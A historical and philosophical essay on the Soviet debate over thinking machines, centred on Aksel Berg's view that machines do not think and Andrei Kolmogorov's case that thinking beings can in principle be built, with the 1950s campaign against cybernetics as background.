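# Aksel Berg on thinking machines and the Soviet debate on machine intelligence

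## How thinking machines became a disputed question in the Soviet Union

Aksel Ivanovich Berg (1893–1979) was a Soviet admiral and radio engineer who chaired the Council on Cybernetics of the Soviet Academy of Sciences from 1959 until his death. During the first decade of his chairmanship, Soviet mathematicians, engineers, philosophers and popular writers argued over whether computers could be "thinking machines" or could only calculate. Berg held that machines do not think, though they can take over much mental work. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov held that people could in principle build thinking beings. Neither man could have discussed the question freely in print a few years earlier, because the Soviet press then treated talk of thinking machines as American propaganda.

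Talk of thinking machines had arrived with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). Its central idea is feedback: a controller sends a command, receives a signal about the result, and uses the difference between the intended and actual results to correct the next command. A thermostat works this way, and so does a hand reaching for a glass. Wiener and his followers compared the brain with the electronic computer, neurons with switches, and human memory with computer storage. In the Soviet Union, "cybernetics" later also covered computing and related fields.

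### The campaign against cybernetics

In January 1950 the American magazine *Time* put an early computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Soviet journalists were then looking for material to fill their quota of anti-American propaganda. In May Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, published a scornful reply. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) describes the campaign that followed. Research libraries withdrew Wiener's book from general circulation. Contributors to a 1951 volume on Western philosophy attacked Wiener, among others, for believing that thinking is nothing but operations with signs. In 1954 the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience". The campaign consisted of only about ten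 publications, and Peters found no direct evidence that Stalin had a part in it.

The most detailed attack, *Кому служит кибернетика* ("Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?"), appeared in 1953 in *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy), the country's main philosophy journal, under the pseudonym "Materialist". Materialist objected to comparing the brain to a computer. The London professor John Young had described the brain as a giant computing machine with 15 billion cells, compared with 23,000 valves in the largest existing computer. Materialist did not dispute these numbers, but argued that a living organism differs from a machine in kind, not only in quantity. In Materialist's view, a computer regulates itself, but people have designed every part of it, and it acts only on their instructions.

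Materialist also relied on Ivan Pavlov, whose account of higher nervous activity (the brain processes behind learning, thought and behaviour) was standard in Soviet science. Pavlov taught that speech gives humans a "second signal system" on top of their direct responses to sights and sounds. A robot that moves at a whistle has no such system. Materialist added that cyberneticists had dropped consciousness from their account because nobody could ascribe it to a machine. The inference came from the French physicist Louis de Broglie, who held that since we cannot credit these machines with a consciousness like ours, we cannot equate their operation with our thinking. This argument is serious and does not depend on the surrounding abuse about "learned lackeys of imperialism".

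Yet Materialist warmly praised computers as a great help in designing factories and bridges, and reported that the Soviet Union was using them successfully. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, finds the same division throughout the campaign. The critics condemned man-machine analogies in the study of life and society but did not object to automation or scientific calculation. The government wanted computers for weapons, and a secret decree of January 1950 launched two projects to build large digital machines. In Kiev, the engineer Sergei Lebedev and a small team finished a first computer, the MESM, in December 1951. Over the next two years, mathematicians from the Moscow division that served the bomb and missile programmes travelled there to use it.

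Computer designers protected this work by rejecting comparisons between computers and the brain. In a secret report of 1952, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh remarked that the bourgeois press often made such comparisons, and they called these claims "totally absurd". Specialists also avoided terms that suggested thought. They wrote "storage" instead of "memory", and a colleague advised Lebedev not to use the term "logical operations". The Russian editor of Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication" retitled it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". Gerovitch argues that this caution left specialists with a narrow idea of the computer as a giant calculator, not a tool for modelling organisms or economies.

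There is some dispute about whether philosophers ran a campaign. Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* ("On the History of Cybernetics in the USSR"), points out that Stalin died in March 1953 and that his heirs were too busy fighting over the succession to order a nationwide action. He suspects that the new editor of *Voprosy filosofii* wanted to make a conspicuous start. He also repeats a story that Lebedev's own deputy wrote the 1954 dictionary entry, but the story comes from an anonymous informant in another author's book, and Krushanov himself treats it as no more than possible. His point about 1953 cannot explain the articles of 1950 to 1952, and Gerovitch quotes a May 1952 promise by the Academy's Institute of Philosophy to "criticize and destroy" reactionary trends in bourgeois philosophy. Krushanov has better grounds for doubting that philosophers were solely to blame,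 since a journalist opened the attack.

### The defence of 1955

The reversal began when Anatoly Kitov, a young army engineer, found Wiener's forbidden book in the secret library of a Moscow computer design bureau in 1951 or 1952 (accounts differ) and decided it was serious science. He won over his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, and the two recruited Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician and deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy. According to Peters, the editors of *Voprosy filosofii* agreed to print their article if the Party approved. Party officials replied that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but not overnight, and suggested public lectures first. Kitov and Lyapunov lectured for two years, and the article came out in August 1955.

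Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov (1955), in *Key Features of Cybernetics*, started from information, which gave them a quantity that brains and machines have in common. If a source can send any of n equally likely messages, each message carries log₂ n units of information. A yes-or-no answer carries one unit, and a choice among eight possibilities carries three. Where the messages have unequal probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the measure is

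H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. It makes no difference to the formula whether a nerve or a wire carries the message.

The paper then compared the brain with a computer. A computer is a set of relays that are each on or off. Multiplication and a special addition in which 1 + 1 = 0 are enough to express any rule that turns yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output, so an engineer can build any logical circuit from two simple kinds. A neuron in its normal state also either fires or rests, depending on the impulses it receives from its neighbours, though the paper acknowledged that this picture was very simplified. A programmer could also imitate a conditioned reflex by making the machine respond to a signal more reliably the more often it came, and "forget" the response if the signal stopped coming.

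They wrote that machines "certainly never will replace the human brain", any more than an excavator replaces hands. They argued that the brain keeps working when single cells fail, while one faulty contact can stop a computer, and that the brain's fine wiring is partly random, while a computer's is fixed. Their main reason was that the brain develops itself without limit through creative work. The first two differences describe the computers of 1955, and better engineering might remove them. Only the last is a claim of principle, and they asserted it without much argument. They also expected machines to carry out "more and more complex and new human thought processes", so a reader could take the paper as either a prohibition on thinking machines or a plan for getting closer to them.

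They turned the philosophical accusation back on their critics. Modeling the nervous system with electronic devices, they wrote, was "in itself profoundly materialistic", and the philosophers who denounced cybernetics had reacted to foreign hype without studying the subject. They also claimed Pavlov for their side, arguing that physiologists had so far only been able to observe the brain at work, but could experiment with machine models. They presented Wiener as a critic of capitalism and quoted his remark that information is neither matter nor energy, which they took to mean that a computer's capacity to "think" comes from the program a human has put into it.

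The same issue carried a second defence by Ernest Kolman, a Bolshevik philosopher with a long record of denouncing mathematicians. *Co je to kybernetika* (Kolman, 1956), the Czech version of his article, began with Materialist's attack of 1953. Kolman described cybernetics as partly Russian in origin, which made it easier for a loyal Marxist to accept.

### Two formulas that each side could use

Materialist had called cybernetics a form of mechanicism that was turning into idealism. Kolman hinted that its opponents were the idealists. Both could appeal to dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy. It teaches that everything is matter in motion, which supports the idea that a machine could think. But it also teaches that matter at higher levels of organisation has qualities that cannot be reduced to those of lower levels, which is a reason to doubt that idea.

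Two statements from the Marxist classics made the question harder. In *Anti-Dühring* (1878), Friedrich Engels defined life as the form of existence of protein bodies, which constantly renew their chemical substance. In *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* (1909), Vladimir Lenin described consciousness as the highest product of matter and as a function of the brain, an especially complex piece of matter.

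Read strictly, the formulas rule out machine thought. If life belongs to protein and consciousness belongs to the brain, a machine made of valves and wires can have neither, however fast it calculates. On this reading, anyone who believes machines can think repeats the error of Julien de La Mettrie, the eighteenth-century Frenchman who wrote *Man a Machine*, and explains the higher forms of matter by the laws of the lower. Materialist made this comparison, adding that La Mettrie at least had the excuse of fighting religion.

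But the formulas also permit the opposite reading. If consciousness is a function of matter organised in a certain way, then it involves no soul or other immaterial ingredient, and it is hard to say why a different arrangement of matter could not perform the same function. Insisting that only a brain can ever think starts to look like belief in a special life force, which a materialist has to reject. Engels gave this reading some support. He called his own definition of life inadequate and expected chemists to produce living protein one day, so he did not consider artificial life impossible in itself.

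The argument therefore depended largely on what "function" meant. The word can mean the activity of a particular organ, as digestion is the activity of the stomach, or a job that anything with the right organisation could do. The second sense leads to a functional definition of thought, which defines it by what a system does, whatever the system is made of. Lenin was arguing against philosophers who doubted the priority of matter, so he had no reason to choose between these senses. His formula establishes that thought depends on matter, but it is much weaker evidence about which kinds of matter can produce thought.

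### Berg and the Council on Cybernetics

Berg came to this dispute from the navy. He served as a submarine navigator in the First World War and the Civil War, trained as a radio engineer at the Naval Academy in the 1920s, and became head of a naval research institute for communications in 1932. The secret police arrested him in December 1937 on charges of sabotage and held him until May 1940, when they dropped the case for lack of evidence. During the war he was deputy chairman of the state council on radar, and in 1946 the Academy of Sciences elected him a full member. He became deputy minister of defence in charge of radar in 1953. Gerovitch recounts that Berg, while in that post, had Kitov write a report on Western computing, after which the ministry set up three military computing centres. Berg left the ministry in 1957 because of a severe heart attack.

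On 12 January 1959 the Presidium, the Academy's governing board, created a commission of twenty to draw up a long-term plan for cybernetics. Eight members came from the technical sciences, six from physics and mathematics, and two each from biology and medicine, philology, and economics. *История информатики в России* (Zakharov, Podlovchenko and Fet, 2003), a documentary history of Russian computing, includes both Berg's report for the commission and a later essay by the computer scientist Dmitry Pospelov, which disagree about who chose the members. Pospelov credits Berg with choosing this broad membership. Berg told the Presidium that it had appointed him chairman only after forming the commission, and that he had no say in its membership or its "completely unrealistic" deadline of two weeks. The work took three months, and many members did none of it.

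Berg delivered the report on 10 April 1959. He defined cybernetics as the science of purposeful control over developing processes, and said its task was to make people more effective wherever they have to control something. Most of his examples came from the economy. He remarked that bad management was common and "not yet" punishable under Soviet law. He said managers decided by habit or guesswork, using incomplete information that always came late, while their staffs calculated on wooden abacuses. Computers, he argued, could give them exact figures in time to act on them. He assured the Presidium that automation would not exclude people from control and would change their work only somewhat.

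He then said that some scholars and officials who opposed cybernetics knew nothing about it, disliked it for that reason, and rejected it in advance as an anti-Marxist bourgeois invention. He compared the damage they did to that done by "some of our philosophers", who several years before had held back electronic computing on the pretext that someone credited mathematical machines with the ability to think. Wiener's books had appeared in Russian ten years late, and Soviet scientists had not abandoned Marxism as a result.

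Berg's complaint is only partly accurate. Gerovitch shows that computer building had the support of secret decrees, generous funding and Stalin's personal attention during the campaign. The use of computers in biology, economics and the study of society did suffer, but Gerovitch judges that military secrecy kept civilians in these fields away from computers even more effectively than ideology did. Berg, who had recently been a deputy minister of defence, mentioned only the philosophers. He treated the question of whether machines think as a pretext, a remark by an unnamed "someone" that had been used to obstruct useful machines. He did not tell the Presidium that machines think, or that the philosophers had been wrong to deny it.

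The commission asked for a permanent council, and the Presidium created one at that session, with Berg as chairman and Lyapunov as his deputy. Uvarov, in a history of the Council, names Berg as its initiator. The Council soon protected fields that had suffered under Stalin, including genetics and structural linguistics, and in 1961 it began a series of volumes called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. That October, the Party adopted a new programme at its Twenty-Second Congress that called for the wide use of cybernetics and computers in industry, research, planning, accounting and management. This made cybernetics official policy seven years after the dictionary had called it a pseudoscience.

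## Berg: machines do not think, but much mental work can be automated

Berg's April 1959 report left open what he thought about thinking machines, but in a private note that September he wrote that a machine has no consciousness. He returned to the subject of the brain and thought in private notes in March and April 1962.

In print, Berg first addressed philosophers, with the article *Some problems in cybernetics* (1960) in *Voprosy filosofii*, the journal that had carried Materialist's attack seven years earlier. He made his bluntest statement in 1962, "Machines do not think and never will," and added that only combinations of living nerve cells that form a human brain can think. Zakharov and colleagues start their quotation partway through the passage and do not name the work it comes from. Berg's article "Science of the Greatest Possibilities," published in the magazine *Priroda* (Nature)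 in July 1962, may be the source, but the matching year is weak evidence.

In 1963 Berg co-signed the foreword to the collection *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics*. It opens with Kolmogorov's case that people can in principle create thinking beings, and closes with Berg's article "Cybernetics in the Service of Communism". A year later Berg wrote the preface to the Russian edition of *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines*, by the American information scientist Mortimer Taube. Bardi (2024), in *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*, treats Taube's book as still deserving the attention of historians and philosophers of science.

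In 1968, Berg, Kolman and the science writer Viktor Pekelis signed a much fuller statement, the foreword to another collection, *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kolman and Pekelis 1968). They were more careful than Berg had been in 1962, and wrote that no cyberneticist or mathematician could yet prove that an artificial thinking being was possible, or explain how to make one. This is a much weaker claim than "never". The softer wording may not be Berg's own, since three people signed the text.

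### Living cells

In his 1962 sentence, Berg made thought depend on a particular material, and in 1968 he and his colleagues quoted Lenin's formula about the brain. Berg's sentence is hard to fault as a description of every thinker known at the time, but like Lenin's formula, it leaves open whether another material could also produce thought. If nerve cells matter because they are alive, Berg needed to show why growth or metabolism is necessary for, say, following an argument.

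He was also inconsistent about which brains can think, saying in one place that animals do and in another that only humans do. He may have used "think" in a wider sense for animals than for people, which would remove the contradiction. The difference still matters for his case, because a dog has living nerve cells but no language or trade. If dogs think, thought does not require human society, and Berg loses one of his main arguments against machines. But living nerve cells are not enough if only humans think, and something else has to explain why dogs don't.

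In the 1968 foreword, the signatories conceded that a future science might create living material artificially and grow organisms with some mental life. But they saw hardly any reason to call such organisms "machines", and wrote that stretching the words "machine" and "living organism" until they merged would only cause confusion.

This protects the claim that machines never think, but only by making it true by definition. If anything that thinks no longer counts as a machine, an engineer could still build a thinking being, and the claim would only prevent us from calling it a machine. Berg's 1962 view was stronger, since he named a material that thought requires. But a laboratory that grew nerve cells artificially might satisfy even that requirement.

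### Society and the senses

Berg's second argument was that nobody thinks alone. He and his colleagues argued that consciousness receives part of the world's information through the sense organs, from two equally important sources, nature and other people. People who work together need to exchange information, so they develop languages and codes, and thought and consciousness arise from this shared work. Berg and his colleagues concluded that "intelligence" is a relative term that applies only to social beings and has no meaning outside society.

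This is a plausible account of how humans come to think. A child who never met another person would not learn to speak, and would probably never do arithmetic either. But how humans acquired an ability does not determine whether anything else can have it. Aircraft can fly even though they did not evolve as birds did. To rule out thinking machines, Berg had to show either that machines can never take part in society or that taking part would not enable them to think.

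Describing thought in terms of information makes this argument harder to defend. In 1955, Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov had used a measure of information that is the same for a nerve and a wire. An engineer can connect a computer to a camera or a microphone, and people can exchange messages with it. Berg could reply that a camera is not an eye and that exchanging messages is not the same as living and working among people. This reply is partly convincing, since a machine of the 1960s had no needs to satisfy and no work of its own to share. However, it supports a claim only about the machines then in use, and Berg's claim was about all possible machines.

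### Algorithms and programs

Berg also argued that a machine carries out only those operations that people can express as an algorithm, an exact step-by-step rule that solves every problem of a given class, such as the rule for long division. No one has such a rule for writing a good novel or for noticing that a question is worth asking.

Taube's book rests on a similar distinction. He argued that computers manipulate symbols by formal rules, while a translator has to deal with meaning, which no set of formal rules captures. He attacked inflated claims about computers but did not object to their ordinary uses, which is probably why Berg, who wanted computers in factories and ministries, introduced the book to Soviet readers.

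The argument also depends on a second premise, that some thinking follows no algorithm. The fact that nobody has written down the rule for an activity is only weak evidence that no rule exists. People speak their own language correctly without being able to state its grammar, and the brain might follow rules that a person cannot report. Machines that learn pose a further difficulty. The programmer supplies a rule for changing the machine's behaviour in response to experience, and need not know what behaviour will result. The machine still follows an algorithm, but the algorithm does not contain the solution in any form its author could have written out beforehand.

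Berg and colleagues described machines that write their own programs, respond to random changes around them, find a shorter method after solving a number of related problems, and refuse a wrongly stated problem. They also included the "almost fantastic" case of machines that reproduce themselves or build improved versions. But they argued that in every case the machine does these things only because a person designed it for a specific purpose and put that purpose into its program.

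That may well be true, but it concerns where the machine's purposes come from, and the dispute was about whether the machine thinks. A pupil who learns geometry because a teacher insists on it is still doing geometry. Another weakness of the answer is that nothing a machine achieved could count against it, because the answer's defenders could always trace the result back to a designer.

The algorithm argument is better in this respect because it implies that machines will fail at some tasks, and people can test whether they do. The foreword shows how risky such predictions were. In 1955 the French physician Paul Cossa claimed that a machine could not go beyond a framework fixed in advance, learn, move from the concrete to the abstract, or exercise criticism. Thirteen years later, Berg and his co-signatories called most of these claims groundless. They attributed the change to the rapid growth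 of theory and to faster, more reliable hardware, which could by then perform many millions of elementary operations a second. They did not ask whether their own doubts might also prove groundless.

They quoted Marx's remark that mankind sets itself only such problems as it can solve. They argued that the problem of making a thinking being was premature because the conditions for solving it did not yet exist. But Marx went on to say that a problem arises only when those conditions exist or are at least forming. Soviet mathematicians had been discussing this problem in public for years by 1968, so the quotation, read literally, supports Kolmogorov.

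### What machines could take over

Berg still thought computing centres could run the whole economy. In 1961 he published an article with Kitov and Lyapunov on automating the management of the national economy, which proposed joining such centres in a single state network. The proposal applied feedback to an entire country. Enterprises would report what they had produced and what they lacked, and the centres would compare these figures with the economic plan, calculate corrections and send them back in time for the enterprises to act on them. This responded to the complaint in Berg's 1959 report about late figures and wooden abacuses, but the state never built the network.

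A plan on this scale seems to sit badly with the view that machines only follow rules. Linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had developed in 1939, helps to show how the two fit together. Suppose a planner has to decide on the quantities x₁ to xₙ of n products. The task is to make the sum

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

as large as possible without using more labour, steel or electricity than the country has. The numbers c₁ to cₙ express how much each product is worth. Once somebody has fixed them, a computer can find the best quantities by an algorithm, however many products there are. The algorithm does not determine whether a tractor should count for more than a piano. Someone who holds that people put the purposes into machines can therefore hand over nearly all the labour of planning and still say that people decide.

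In practice the division is less clear, because someone who reads only the computer's results depends on the figures and simplifications behind them and may be unable to overrule it. Berg had assured the Presidium that people would stay in control. He treated this as following from the nature of machines, but it depends at least as much on how people organise the work around the machines.

He had similar hopes for other kinds of mental work. Information machines would store and search the scientific literature, which was growing faster than anyone could read it. Teaching machines would take over part of instruction. In medicine, Berg and colleagues listed diagnosis, the design of artificial limbs, and devices that replace a self-regulating organ during an operation or illness. They expected cybernetics to bring the rigour of physics and mathematics to education, psychology and psychiatry,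 and noted that it had already reached economics, law and linguistics.

These plans rested on Berg's low opinion of the unaided brain. He described it as slow, forgetful and fragile, and argued that people needed machines to keep pace with the growth of knowledge and the complexity of modern production. The defenders of 1955 had stressed how well the brain survives the loss of single cells, but Berg was interested in how brains and machines compared at the work of a ministry, where it matters that a clerk tires, forgets figures and adds slowly.

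This explains why Berg, who wrote that machines would "never" think, also said the question did not interest him. It hardly mattered for his purposes, because an enterprise that needs a delivery schedule benefits equally whether the machine thinks about schedules or merely calculates them. Berg needed to know whether someone could describe the work exactly enough to program it, so his denial that machines think did not rule out automating any job.

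### Whether machines could be dangerous

Berg's remarks on danger are reassuring. He said machines would not replace humanity or form a society of their own. The second claim follows naturally from his social theory of thought, since beings with no common life or labour would have nothing to build a society from. In 1968 Berg and colleagues mentioned that some scholars were discussing the displacement of people by machines, but they did not treat it as a threat. They also gave an example of machines that build improved versions of themselves, without adding any caution. Berg did not warn in any of these statements that machines might harm people or escape human control.

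Even if his reasons are sound, they do not justify so much confidence. A machine can do damage without thinking. Wiener had pointed out in 1960 that a machine might pursue exactly the purpose its makers gave it, faster than they could intervene, and that the purpose might turn out not to be what they wanted. This danger arises precisely when a machine follows its program. The danger would be considerable in a computer network that managed a whole country's supply of food and fuel.

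### Conviction or prudence

Berg had good political reasons to deny that machines think. He had been a prisoner of the secret police, and the Council he chaired protected fields that had once been under suspicion. Machine thinking was still a delicate subject in 1961, when Kolmogorov, answering an inquiry from Berg, acknowledged that the president of the Academy might want to stop a popular account of his lecture. A firm "never" from Berg would have reassured anyone who suspected cybernetics of reducing people to machines.

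Some of the language of 1968 also reflects the politics of the time. Berg and colleagues wrote that people who ascribe life and consciousness to machines have something in common "objectively", whatever their intentions, with those who deny that consciousness exists. This is a milder version of Materialist's charge. Soviet polemicists had long used "objectively" in this way to hold opponents responsible for views they did not profess.

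But Berg's private notes count against the idea that he was only being careful. In a note he wrote for himself in September 1959, he took the same side as he later did in public. The note predates Kolmogorov's lecture of April 1961, so Berg did not invent his position to distance himself from a controversial colleague. A man with his past might have been guarded even in his own papers, but caution could also have led him to avoid the subject, and he had no need to return to it in private in the spring of 1962.

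Berg's work as an editor also suggests that he was sincere. He put his name to two collections that opened with Kolmogorov's opposing view, in the second under the heading "Only an Automaton? No, a Thinking Being!" An official concerned mainly with safety would more likely have left it out. Zakharov and colleagues also think the two men differed in their basic convictions. The best explanation is that Berg believed what he wrote and also found it useful. Prudence may explain the emphatic "never" and the quotations from Lenin, but it does not explain why he held the view in private.

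## Kolmogorov: thinking beings can in principle be built

Kolmogorov, who had put probability theory on its modern footing in 1933, was still cautious about machines in 1959. In a foreword that year to the Russian edition of *Introduction to Cybernetics*, by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, he took a position consistent with Berg's, writing that the "purposeful" work of machines has no independence and is only a technical appendage to the purposeful activity of people. In his lecture "Automata and Life", given at Moscow University on 6 April 1961, Kolmogorov counted himself among the "extremely reckless" cyberneticists, who see no limit in principle to analysing life, including human consciousness, by the methods of cybernetics. *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia* (Pospelov and Fet, 1998) reprints both texts.

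Kolmogorov had prepared the lecture for researchers and graduate students in mathematics, but it became a public event. N. G. Rychkova, who worked in his laboratory, wrote the printed version for a popular magazine, and Kolmogorov noted in his preface that some of the wording, and therefore some shades of meaning, were hers. The preface, dated 25 August 1961, also contains five theses in his own words, which are the most reliable guide to his views.

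Kolmogorov began with Engels's definition of life as a form of existence of protein bodies. He wrote that this was correct as long as people knew only life on Earth, but space travellers might meet living or even thinking beings with a different structure, so science needed a more general definition. He then argued that the digital character of computers does not seriously limit their use as models of life and thought. A system of very many elements can acquire qualitatively new properties, even if each element only does arithmetic. Opponents of thinking machines relied on the special qualities of highly organised matter, but under Kolmogorov's wording a machine could have such qualities too.

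Kolmogorov's third thesis was that artificial thinking beings are possible if people define thought by function. He also warned that real progress was much more modest than popular books and articles suggested. He wrote that understanding how the brain creates does not diminish the value and beauty of what people create.

### Thought defined by function

Kolmogorov argued that anyone who defines "living" or "thinking" purely by function has to accept that living and thinking beings can in principle be created artificially. He gave as an example a definition under which any material system counts as thinking if one can sensibly discuss problems of modern science or literature with it. His conclusion also depends on the premise, which he stated at the end of the lecture, that human beings are material systems of finite complexity. If they are, a finite material system can already hold such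 a discussion, and there is no obvious reason why people could not build another.

Critics can reject the definition, as Berg did in 1962 when he reserved thought for living nerve cells, but if they accept it, they have to name something that would prevent every possible machine from meeting it. Much of the lecture deals with such proposed obstacles.

Kolmogorov defined thought by function mainly because we know other minds only from outside. He admitted that nobody had yet defined will, thought or emotion exactly, but insisted that a scientific definition was possible. Without one, he said, we have no defence against solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. He presented this approach as a continuation of Pavlov's programme of studying behaviour objectively. Like the defenders of 1955, he was invoking an authority the critics relied on.

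Kolmogorov thought that behaviour could be hard to interpret. He imagined an observer with no sympathy for humans, who watches them as we watch an anthill. The observer could work out what railway timetables are for, because people who lose them miss their trains. A concert would be harder to explain. Many people gather in a large room, a few climb onto a platform and make disorderly movements, the rest sit quietly, and then everyone leaves without discussing it. The observer might take this for a breakdown in the machine.

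Kolmogorov's example works better as a sufficient condition for thought than as a complete definition. He said that anyone who watches a cat or dog closely can tell what it is thinking, although neither can discuss literature. He also wanted to allow for intelligent beings very different from us, perhaps a thin film of mould on rocks, and such a being might not be able to discuss literature either.

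For the same reason, Kolmogorov was not quite satisfied with the question the British mathematician Alan Turing asked in 1950, whether a machine could be indistinguishable from a person. He thought it more interesting to ask whether people could create new life as highly organised as ours but possibly very different. The Czech philosopher Ladislav Tondl (1963), in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* ("On the Discussion of the Prospects of Cybernetics"), raised a further problem with Turing's approach, that a person may be wrongly convinced that a machine thinks. Kolmogorov's test partly shares this problem. It does not require the machine to deceive anyone, but somebody still has to judge whether its conversation is sensible.

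### Definitions, purposes and unsolvable problems

Some opponents ruled out machine reproduction by defining a machine as something that people have to make artificially each time. Kolmogorov considered this a stubborn refusal to look into interesting questions, hidden behind an artificially narrow use of words. Changing the meaning of "machine" does not answer the questions he was asking, which were whether machines could reproduce and evolve into better ones, feel joy or sadness, and set themselves tasks that their designers had not set.

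Kolmogorov's account of purpose shows that purposes need not come from a designer. This bears on the argument, which Berg and his co-signatories later made, that a machine's purposes always do. Many cyberneticists defined their subject as the study of systems with goals fixed in advance, but Kolmogorov found this too narrow because it left out the origin of goals. In living nature, unfit specimens die and fit ones multiply, and ordinary cause and effect eventually produces organisms that protect themselves and reproduce. He asked whether a growing crystal acts purposefully, and called it an intermediate form. If purposes arose once without a designer, they could presumably arise again in machines that reproduce and vary, though he did not describe how to build such machines.

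A more mathematical objection came from the theory of algorithms. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within that system. Mathematicians later found classes of problems that no algorithm can solve. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Some people concluded that machines can develop formal systems, but only humans can find the answers that lie outside them.

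Kolmogorov replied that this argument compares a real machine with an imaginary human who can answer any question correctly and carry out formal calculations of unlimited complexity. By that standard, humans cannot think either. To meet it, he joked, mankind would have to settle the stars, spread its calculations through infinite space and hand them down to later generations. Tondl agreed, pointing out that people cannot solve algorithmically unsolvable problems either. People sometimes get closer to an answer by approximation or by trial and error, but machines can do this too.

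Kolmogorov's reply does not prove that people and machines have the same abilities, but it does show that the unsolvable problems are not evidence of a difference. A mathematician can step outside a formal system and see that a statement the system cannot prove is true, but only by knowing that the system is free of contradictions. If the system is complicated, perhaps nobody can know that. A designer can also give a machine further rules for reasoning about the original system. These rules have limits too, but nobody has shown that the mathematician is free of such limits.

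### Digital machines and the size of the brain

A digital computer moves between separate states, while much of what people do looks continuous. In the version of his lecture that Berg and colleagues printed in 1968, Kolmogorov pointed out that a slalom skier plans and follows a smooth curve, and that the triple jump and the pole vault also depend on continuous movement. He did not think this ruled out digital models, because the brain's sense of a continuous line most likely rests on a discrete mechanism. A computer can also follow a curve in steps so small that the difference has no practical effect.

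People also objected that chance plays a part in the brain. Kolmogorov answered that engineers can introduce chance into automata, but he warned against doing it carelessly. Programmers often used a long tape of random numbers prepared in advance, and after enough reuse the numbers stopped being random for their purposes. He concluded that living organisms combine discrete with continuous mechanisms and fixed rules with chance, but that the discrete mechanisms play the leading part. He gave little support for this last judgement about biology, but his case needed only the weaker claim that nobody had shown any fundamental limit on what discrete mechanisms can do.

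The most common doubt was about the brain's complexity. The cerebral cortex has roughly 10¹⁰ nerve cells, far more than the number of elements in any computer of the time. Kolmogorov thought this comparison made the task look harder than it was, because conscious thought handles little information. He said a slalom skier takes in and processes more information in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of intense work on an idea. He therefore expected a model of conscious thought to need far fewer elements than a model of the whole brain.

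To show which numbers really are too big, he divided them into small, medium and large. His example of a small number was three switches connected to a lamp. Each switch points left or right, so together they have 2³ = 8 positions. An electrician can wire the lamp to be on or off in each position, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible arrangements, and a patient person could write them all down. In general, n switches have 2ⁿ positions and therefore

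2^(2ⁿ)

possible arrangements. For five switches this is 2³² = 4,294,967,296. A person writing down one arrangement a second would need 136 years, so for a person five is no longer small.

A number is medium if nobody can go through all the arrangements of that many elements, but someone can still go through the elements themselves. One person can shake hands with each of a thousand people in a hall, but could not try out every possible grouping of them. A number is large if nobody can go through even the elements, but people can still devise a system of names for them. Kolmogorov gave these rough values:

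| Numbers | For a person | For a machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 3 | 10 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| Large | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10^(10¹⁰) |

He set the machine's value in the top row too high, since ten switches allow 2¹⁰²⁴ arrangements, a 309-digit number, and no computer could work through that many. He meant the values only as orders of magnitude, however, and a lower figure would help his argument. A faster machine moves the limits within each category, but it does not make a person's medium numbers small or a person's large numbers medium. Neither people nor machines can therefore solve a problem that requires going through a large number of cases.

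This weakens the objection from complexity. The number of cells in the cortex is only a medium number for a machine. People cannot think by searching through a large number of cases, so a machine does not have to do so to match them. Kolmogorov reached this conclusion without using infinity and recommended that cyberneticists look for problems that people can solve without exhaustive search.

The argument shows that the number of cells is not a barrier, but does not explain how to organise that many elements into a mind. Kolmogorov said that a mathematical theorem obviously does not "sit" in a single nerve cell, and that the brain must arrange things quite differently. Tondl asked how, and doubted that cybernetics alone could find the answer.

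Tondl also considered reliability a more serious practical problem than size. If each element of a machine works for a million hours on average before it fails, then in a machine with 10¹⁰ elements about three will fail every second. The designer therefore has to make a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Tondl did not regard this as an absolute limit, since brains make mistakes and fall ill too.

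Tondl quotes a different objection from the engineers I. I. Artobolevsky and A. E. Kobrinsky. They agreed that automata would become more and more capable, but argued that the machines would do things in their own way, and that the more human features people built into them, the more important the remaining differences would appear. Tondl compared this with the history of tools, in which the stone hammer resembles a fist, while the steam hammer strikes much better but hardly resembles one. But the example supports Kolmogorov, because a steam hammer still hammers, and if we define thought by function, a machine that thinks in an unfamiliar way is still thinking.

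### The machine that composed songs

Kolmogorov was much more critical of what cyberneticists said they had already achieved. In the lecture, which Berg and colleagues included in full, he complained that even serious journals occasionally printed poor work on machines that composed music. He described a machine that stores the notes of about 70 cowboy songs or hymns. It starts with four consecutive notes from one song and searches all the songs for that sequence. It picks one of the matches at random and copies the note that comes next. Then it repeats the search with the latest four notes, gradually building a new melody.

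The result depends on how many notes have to match. If only two have to match, many songs contain the same pair, so the machine can continue in almost any direction and produces noise. If seven have to match, it will almost never find the same notes in a different song, so it reproduces the original song to the end.

This change happens quickly. If each of the 70 songs has, say, 100 notes chosen from 12 pitches, the machine has about 7,000 places to search. Two notes can form only 144 pairs, so each pair occurs about fifty times on average. Seven notes can form nearly 36 million sequences, so a chance match with another song is very unlikely. Real songs share common patterns and match more often, but the choice still shrinks rapidly as the required match gets longer. At four notes, the machine joins recognisable fragments of several songs, which is why the result sounds vaguely like a cowboy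 song. Kolmogorov mocked enthusiasts who said that a longer match would give serious classical music and a shorter one modern jazz.

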